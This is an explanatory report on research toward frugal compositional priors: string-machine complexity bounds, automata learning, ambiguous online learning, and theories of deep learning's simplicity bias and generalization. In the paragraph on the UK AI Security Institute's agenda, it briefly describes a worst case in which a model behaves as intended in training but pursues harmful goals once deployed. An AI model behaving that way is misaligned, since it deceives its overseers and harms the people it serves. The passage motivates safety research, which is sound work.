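In the forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) explain that the original framework had no general way to bound running time and no guarantee against exponentially long outputs. They looked for restrictions that prevent such growth.

Their main tool is the filtered set, in which every element has a whole number as its degree. They give degrees to the arrows of a category, and the degree of a chain of arrows is at most the sum of the degrees of its parts. For strings, the degree can be the length. Each variable of a transducer also has an allowance of the form ax + b, where a limits how many copies of the transducer's auxiliary inputs the variable may hold. The transducer reads its primary input step by step, while the auxiliary inputs are ready-made pieces that it can insert into its output. A transducer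 would need ever larger allowances to keep doubling a variable, but it has only finitely many states, so there is a largest allowance and the doubling has to stop.

Cataltepe and Kosoy turn this into a theorem for transducers that have finitely many output states and in which a is at least 1 for every variable at the start. Each auxiliary input then appears in the output at most a fixed number of times, however long the primary input is. The size of an output is at most

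p · (size of the primary input) + q · (size of the largest auxiliary input) + r,

where p, q and r depend only on the transducer. If one wires a fixed number of such transducers together without a meta-vertex, the total amount they have to read therefore grows at most linearly with the size of the machine's inputs. This bounds the machine's running time, provided that one also has a bound on the time each transducer needs for a given input. A weaker condition, which requires only b to be positive, still gives a polynomial bound.

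The linear bound applies to a machine of fixed size, but its constant can grow exponentially as the machine gets longer. Thirty transducers in a row that each double their input multiply it by more than a billion. For machines built by adding one transducer at a time, Cataltepe and Kosoy prove that the total reading stays polynomial in the number N of transducers under three conditions:

- r grows at most polynomially with N.
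- p + q stays below a fixed limit.
- p + q exceeds 1 at most about log N times.

A chain of a thousand transducers may thus include ten that double their input, which multiplies the size by about a thousand. These conditions are sufficient, but not necessary, for a chain to run in polynomial time. They matter most for the meta-vertex, because a machine may build a chain as long as its own input.

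A prior also needs a measure of description length. One could add up the sizes of the transducers' tables for machines without a meta-vertex. But Cataltepe and Kosoy point out that this length does not limit the running time of machines that build others. A prior based on it would still favour some short machines that take too long to run. They propose defining a machine's degree to measure how much it can enlarge its inputs, but have not worked out how to do this at higher levels.

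Cataltepe and Kosoy conjecture that finite-state string machines without a meta-vertex recognise only regular languages, the same ones that ordinary automata recognise, but they only sketch a proof. If the conjecture holds, wiring makes descriptions shorter but doesn't let the machines recognise any new languages.

A single meta-vertex does let a machine recognise new languages. Cataltepe and Kosoy construct a machine that recognises palindromes. No finite automaton can do this, because it would have to store the first half of a string of any length. Their machine reads the string and builds a chain of three-state checkers in reverse order, then sends the same string through the chain. Each checker removes a symbol before passing the string on, so for a string of 1,000 symbols the checkers read about 500,000 symbols.

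Cataltepe and Kosoy think that machines with a limited number of levels probably recognise only context-free languages, the ones a nondeterministic automaton with a single stack can recognise. Kosoy's earlier equality test seems to contradict this. A transducer can split an input such as 011#011 at the marker and pass the halves to the test, which would let a machine recognise the language of all strings of the form w#w, a standard example of a language that is not context-free.

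All these results are for deterministic machines. Hypotheses about an uncertain world would need a probabilistic version, which Cataltepe and Kosoy leave to later work.

### Running a machine and learning it

These theorems bound the resources needed to run a known machine. A frugal language must also let an agent plan with a machine and learn which machine describes the world.

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm is the standard efficient method for learning automata. The learner can ask whether the unknown automaton accepts a string. It can also propose a complete automaton, and if the proposal is wrong, it receives a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. The learner records the answers in a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. If two beginnings have different rows, they must lead to different states.

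Suppose the hidden automaton accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string but not the string 1, so they lead to different states. The string 11 behaves like the empty string, and adding a 0 never changes the state. The learner therefore correctly proposes an automaton with two states. In general, every wrong proposal reveals at least one new state, so learning an automaton with s states takes at most s proposals. The number of test strings is polynomial in s and the length of the longest counterexample.

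But s can be exponentially larger than the description of a string machine. In the periodic example, Angluin's algorithm has to distinguish all 2,048 states, while a learner designed to find a period could identify the automaton with 11 questions. It would ask about 1, 10, 100 and so on until the automaton first rejected a string, which would happen when the 1 was followed by ten zeros. For period 20, the same method takes 21 questions, while Angluin's table needs about two million different rows. Using the known structure can therefore save an exponential amount of work, but this requires finding an algorithm that works for a whole language, not just one example.

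No such algorithm can exist for all string machines if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A chain like the one in the periodic example computes an intersection of automata, and Angluin and Kharitonov's hardness result covers such intersections. Cataltepe and Kosoy's restrictions still allow these chains, because running a series of tests that pass the string on unchanged takes little compute. To be learnable, string machines need further restrictions or a weaker guarantee, such as Kosoy's proposed regret bound that allows exponential losses for the patternless part of a description.

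Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, study a learner that sees only strings from the language and is also told which symbols could come next at each point. They too measure an automaton's size by its number of states. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, ask when learning a problem in parts is more efficient than learning it as a whole. Their test case is learning to predict the outcome of a sequence of steps in an automaton.

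### Partial models and sequence prediction

In February 2025, *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) still listed string machines as a possible project. It also listed compositional control theory, without explaining it. A typical project was to write a more detailed or rigorous account of an existing idea and perhaps prove some basic results. Kosoy later cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding.

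In June 2025, Kosoy published *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which approaches the problem from the learning side. Kosoy announced it as a "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory". The idea is that an agent could learn a model one part at a time, which requires a definition of a partial model. In the paper, a hypothesis can allow several possible outcomes. For example, it might allow rain or sunshine after a cloudy day, but not snow.

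The learner also predicts a set of outcomes. The prediction is correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. Suppose the true hypothesis allows rain and sunshine but forbids snow. If it rains, "rain or sunshine" is correct, while "rain, sunshine or snow" is wrong. The learner therefore cannot list every outcome to be safe, and it cannot tell from the weather alone whether snow was possible.

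Kosoy proves that every hypothesis class falls into one of three groups. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N. Over a million rounds, the last two are about a thousand and about a million mistakes.

This theorem concerns the number of mistakes, not computing time, and does not show that learning in parts is faster. In the announcement, Kosoy also reported unpublished results on a measure of how hard a class is to learn in this setting. The measure behaves well under some ways of splitting a class into simpler ones. But attempts to derive efficient compositional algorithms "haven't produced much so far". Kosoy was more optimistic about other approaches, partly because a simpler setting, in which the learner predicts only one outcome, seemed more natural given the group's work on reinforcement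 learning.

Kosoy later announced *Stringological Sequence Prediction I* as the first of at least three planned papers. Pulse Augur, a site that summarises AI news, describes the paper as introducing new algorithms and concepts for predicting sequences. In the announcement, Kosoy describes the series as the first major inroad into the search for frugal compositional languages. By that description, Kosoy does not regard string machines or ambiguous learning as a major advance on the problem. Sequence prediction is also a narrower task than the one in the 2023 text, because the learner only forecasts and does not have to act or plan.

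Compositional learning theory is now one of three main focus areas of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), Kosoy's research group. In the funding application *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy writes that the theory is meant to explain how learners can use compositional patterns in the world to exponentially reduce the data and computing time they need. At the time, the group consisted of Kosoy and Alex Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. It applied for money for a third researcher but did not receive it.

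At least one project outside the group builds on Kosoy's recent work on frugal compositional languages. The project, supported by a small grant listed on the funding platform Manifund, is a search for a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity. According to the project description, Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and does not properly rank individual hypotheses. Changing the universal machine can shift its values by up to a constant, which can reverse the order of two hypotheses of similar length.

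## Deep learning as a possible answer, 2023 to 2026

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, already learn with a frugal prior. Nobody has written down the language for that prior. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that reduces error on the training examples. The architecture, the random starting weights and the training method make some functions more likely to be learned than others. This tendency, called inductive bias, acts much like a prior, though nobody specifies it explicitly, so a rigorous theory of it could reveal what the frugal prior looks like.

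Kosoy does not prioritise that theory because academic researchers already give it a lot of attention and a breakthrough could help people build more capable AI. Kosoy still thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on it if they are especially well placed to do so and disciplined enough to withhold results when necessary.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives such theory more weight. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, argues that infinitely many functions match the training data but differ elsewhere, so inductive bias determines how a model behaves in new situations. In the worst case, a model acts as intended during training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. The agenda also lists Kosoy's question, whether there is an Occam-style language with planning and regret computable in polynomial time, among those on which AISI knows of no prior work.

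### Why good predictions need an explanation

Classical learning theory explains good predictions by the size of the hypothesis class. If a function from a class H fits m random examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples is at most

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions that give a yes or no for each combination. With 64 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate is about 1.4, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

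Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks can fit randomly assigned training labels perfectly. When trained on real labels, the same networks predict well on new images. The class of functions is the same in both cases, so its size cannot explain why the networks generalize only when the labels are real.

A bias toward simple functions might explain how a network that can express many functions still generalizes from limited data. If a prior gives the function f a weight P(f), then ln(1/P(f)) can replace ln |H| in the generalization bound. For a function with weight 2⁻²⁰, the bound falls to about 0.26, no matter how many other functions the network can express.

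In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias for functions of seven inputs. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they used a measure based on how well a standard compression method shortens a function's list of 128 outputs. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability.

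The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while the probability of each one roughly halves, so a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias toward simplicity would be much less useful. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−0.8K), where K is its complexity in bits, functions with a complexity of 120 bits would together be about a million times as likely as those with 20 bits.

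Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on these, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex targets. Even the weakly biased networks gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was too little to offset the number of complex functions. On small sets of handwritten digits and photographs, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution also made predictions worse.

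This is good evidence that networks have an Occam bias, the first of Kosoy's four requirements. The experiment does not test whether learning stays feasible for large problems, because the training set contained half of all possible inputs. Mingard and colleagues expect biases from the training process itself to explain much of the recent progress in large language models.

### Networks trained on random programs

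A network can also acquire a prior from its training data. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source picked at random, and the network is trained to predict each next symbol. The usual training objective, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. Predicting with the Bayesian mixture of all the sources, weighted by how often each one occurs, gives the lowest expected loss. If the sources are random programs, this mixture is a version of the Solomonoff prior with limits on program length and running time.

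In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with programs in a language of seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. They trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on 64 million sequences per network. Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and keep a memory. Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks beat a benchmark calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence, though Grau-Moya and colleagues call this benchmark rather loose. Transformers trained on the program outputs also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

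In a simpler experiment, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*) compared neural networks with a known algorithm that computes the ideal Bayesian forecast exactly. Each symbol in the sequences depended on a varying number of earlier ones. Large transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, matched the algorithm on sequences of the length used in training. On sequences four times as long, the algorithm still worked and the LSTMs got somewhat worse, but the transformers failed. Genewein and colleagues think the transformers probably failed because of how they encode a symbol's position. A network can therefore match Bayesian prediction on its training distribution without having learned a rule that works at every length.

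Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal predictors. If the limits on program length and running time were looser, the programs would include pseudorandom generators, whose output no feasible network can predict if one-way functions exist. In that case, a trained network must be approximating a weaker prior than the time-limited Solomonoff prior. If deep learning does use a frugal prior, it is this weaker one, which these experiments do not identify.

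### What the 2026 theorems prove

The match with Bayesian prediction assumes that the network can express the ideal predictor and that training finds it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examined what happens when training only gets close to that predictor. If a predictor's expected log loss exceeds the minimum by η bits, its total squared forecasting error, averaged over all environments according to the prior, is at most η·ln 2 higher than the ideal predictor's. But in a single environment with prior weight w, the extra error can be of order η/w, which under a Solomonoff prior grows exponentially with the environment's complexity.

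Their proof constructs a predictor that fails in a rare situation. Suppose an environment always begins with a certain string, which the mixture of all environments produces with probability 2⁻³⁰. The predictor treats the next million or so symbols after this string as coin flips, and matches the ideal forecasts everywhere else. The string would appear in about one in a billion training sequences, so the expected loss rises by only about 0.001 bits. In that environment, though, all million forecasts are bad, and their squared errors add up to about 500,000, compared with at most a few dozen for the ideal predictor.

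Li and Teng prove that such predictors exist, but not that training produces them. Kosoy also requires a regret bound in every environment, which a low average loss cannot guarantee. Changing the training data helps with environments one can name in advance. If a family of tasks is increased to 1% of the training sequences, the average extra error on that family is at most of order 100η, plus a constant, however rare the family was originally.

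Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, extends Solomonoff's theory from a single sequence to many separate documents, the kind of data language models learn from. Young puts a prior over universal machines, each with its own Solomonoff prior, and updates the prior over machines on the whole set of documents. Young proves that this produces exactly the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, and that the total excess log loss on the documents is smaller than the description length of their true source. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe and there are a million documents, the average excess is below 0.001 bits per document.

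These theorems describe an uncomputable ideal. Young argues that language models should come to resemble it as they improve, but does not prove this for any network. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments that suggest a gap between current models and the ideal. In these experiments, leading language models systematically violated a condition that any Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data does not matter. Young's main concern is that the ideal is monolithic, since it treats every program separately and compares only outputs. A practical approximation might break computations into modules that it can reuse and combine, which would bring the theory closer to Kosoy's compositional languages.

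### Composition in networks

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argued in 2025 that deep networks succeed because they exploit compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from a modest number of functions that each have only a few inputs. For example, a function of eight variables might consist of seven two-input functions arranged in a tree. A network may need on the order of 10⁸ units to approximate a general function of eight variables to within 0.1, assuming only that the function has bounded slopes. For the tree-structured function, a deep network with the same structure needs about 7 × 10² units, ignoring constants.

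Poggio and colleagues also point out that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a polynomial-size circuit of two-input gates can compute it. The property is therefore common, but it is too weak to ensure feasible learning, since pseudorandom functions also have such circuits. The results cover how compactly a network can express a function and, to some extent, how many examples are needed to determine it. Poggio and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent finds the function.

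Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, asks which weight settings Bayesian learning favours. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so a good solution may occupy a large region of the space of weights. With n examples, Bayesian learning favours the region with the lowest value of roughly

total log loss + λ · ln n,

where the learning coefficient λ is small if many nearby settings are almost as good. With a million examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 10 wins even if its total log loss is up to about 138 higher.

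Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani applied this theory to programs in 2025. They placed the codes of Turing machines in a continuous space by allowing each instruction to be uncertain, and related the geometry around a program to its internal structure. Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry, so Bayesian learning may favour one of them. This kind of simplicity depends on how a program is built as well as on its length, which is desirable in a compositional prior. The result covers how programs can be expressed and which ones an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer, but does not show that gradient descent finds the preferred program or that the search is fast.

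*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2026) explains how reusing parts can speed up a search. A solver that tries candidate solutions in order of their probability needs about 2^ℓ · T steps to find one that takes ℓ bits to describe and T steps to run. A learner that notices a useful piece of code in past solutions can give it a short name. If this shortens the description of a new solution from 40 bits to 20, the search becomes about a million times faster. Genewein and colleagues mention experiments by Shinnick and colleagues in which transformers trained on procedurally generated data developed modular internal structures. Training can therefore sometimes produce reusable parts, but there is no theorem about when it does.

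### Parity

Training can fail to find a function that a model is able to express. One example is parity, whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The two-state automaton in the earlier example of Angluin's algorithm computes parity. A transformer can represent an equally simple solution, but Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found that training misses it.

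Researchers have trained networks to minimise the total number of bits needed to describe the weights and correct the predictions. They prove that minimising such an objective can achieve the best possible compression of any dataset, up to a constant, as a transformer's resources grow. In the proof, they build a transformer that acts as an interpreter and reads a program from adjustable input symbols.

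For the parity test, Shaw and colleagues used a compiler to write one solution directly into the weights. They compared it with networks trained from random starting weights:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled solution | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
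| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The compiled solution therefore scores far better on the objective, but gradient descent did not find it from a random start. Shaw and colleagues identified one possible cause in a simpler network. A short description needs weights that cluster around several values, but the network's adjustable prior over weights collapsed to a single cluster during training.

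Training has a more basic difficulty when the parity is taken over a secret subset of the bits. For a 50-bit string, the subset can be specified with only 50 bits. A little over 50 random examples usually determine it, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations. Gradient descent, however, extracts almost no information about the subset from the examples, for reasons that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah explained in 2017.

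If the answers are written as +1 and −1 and the error is squared, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average of y·g(x), where y is the correct answer and g(x) is the effect of a small change in one weight on the network's output. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and g cannot correlate strongly with many of them. If g is multiplied by each of the 2⁵⁰ parity functions in turn and each product is averaged over all strings, the squares of these averages add up to the average of g². For a typical target, this part of the gradient is therefore about 2⁻²⁵ times the size of g, or one part in 34 million. Detecting it from random samples takes on the order of 10¹⁵ examples.

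A suitable algorithm can learn these parities easily, unlike pseudorandom functions. A frugal language could therefore include them, and if it did, standard gradient training would not be an efficient learner for the whole prior. How much this counts against Kosoy's suggestion depends on whether important real-world patterns resemble secret parities.

Showing the intermediate steps makes the problem much easier. If each example also lists the running parity after every relevant bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, and there are only 50 candidates for that bit. Eran Malach proved in 2023 that even very simple next-symbol predictors can learn any efficiently computable function from data that spells out suitable steps. This is consistent with the cryptographic results, which assume the learner sees only inputs and outputs. Human writing contains many worked solutions,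 which may be partly why language models learn so much from it.

### What current models show about learnability

Li and Teng note that a single language model can translate, write code and reason about mathematics without separate training for each task. What it learns in one domain can also help in another. Genewein and colleagues describe a test in which Chinchilla, a language model trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, while the image format PNG reached 61.7%. These percentages exclude the size of the model, which was far larger than the gigabyte of data in the test.

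Kosoy similarly observes that humans can write code and design rockets, even though evolution selected them for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some general guarantee of learning underlies human intelligence. The breadth of current models is a comparable hint for deep learning. Many useful patterns are evidently learnable with feasible amounts of data and computing time, despite the worst-case hardness results.

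Genewein and colleagues report that transformers with up to 270 million parameters learned to play strong chess without searching through future moves. Most of the test positions were new to them, but they had trained on a chess engine's evaluations of positions from ten million games. The engine had therefore already done the planning, and the transformers did not fully match it. Another transformer-based agent, AdA, adapted to new tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world within a handful of attempts, about as fast as people do. It had trained on a vast set of generated tasks, so the result shows fast learning within a broad family of similar worlds.

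Nobody has yet described the class of environments in which such training succeeds, or proved a regret bound for it. The success of language models also does not show how much experience an agent needs when it starts without human knowledge, because these models learn from the records of people who have already explored the world, including its traps.
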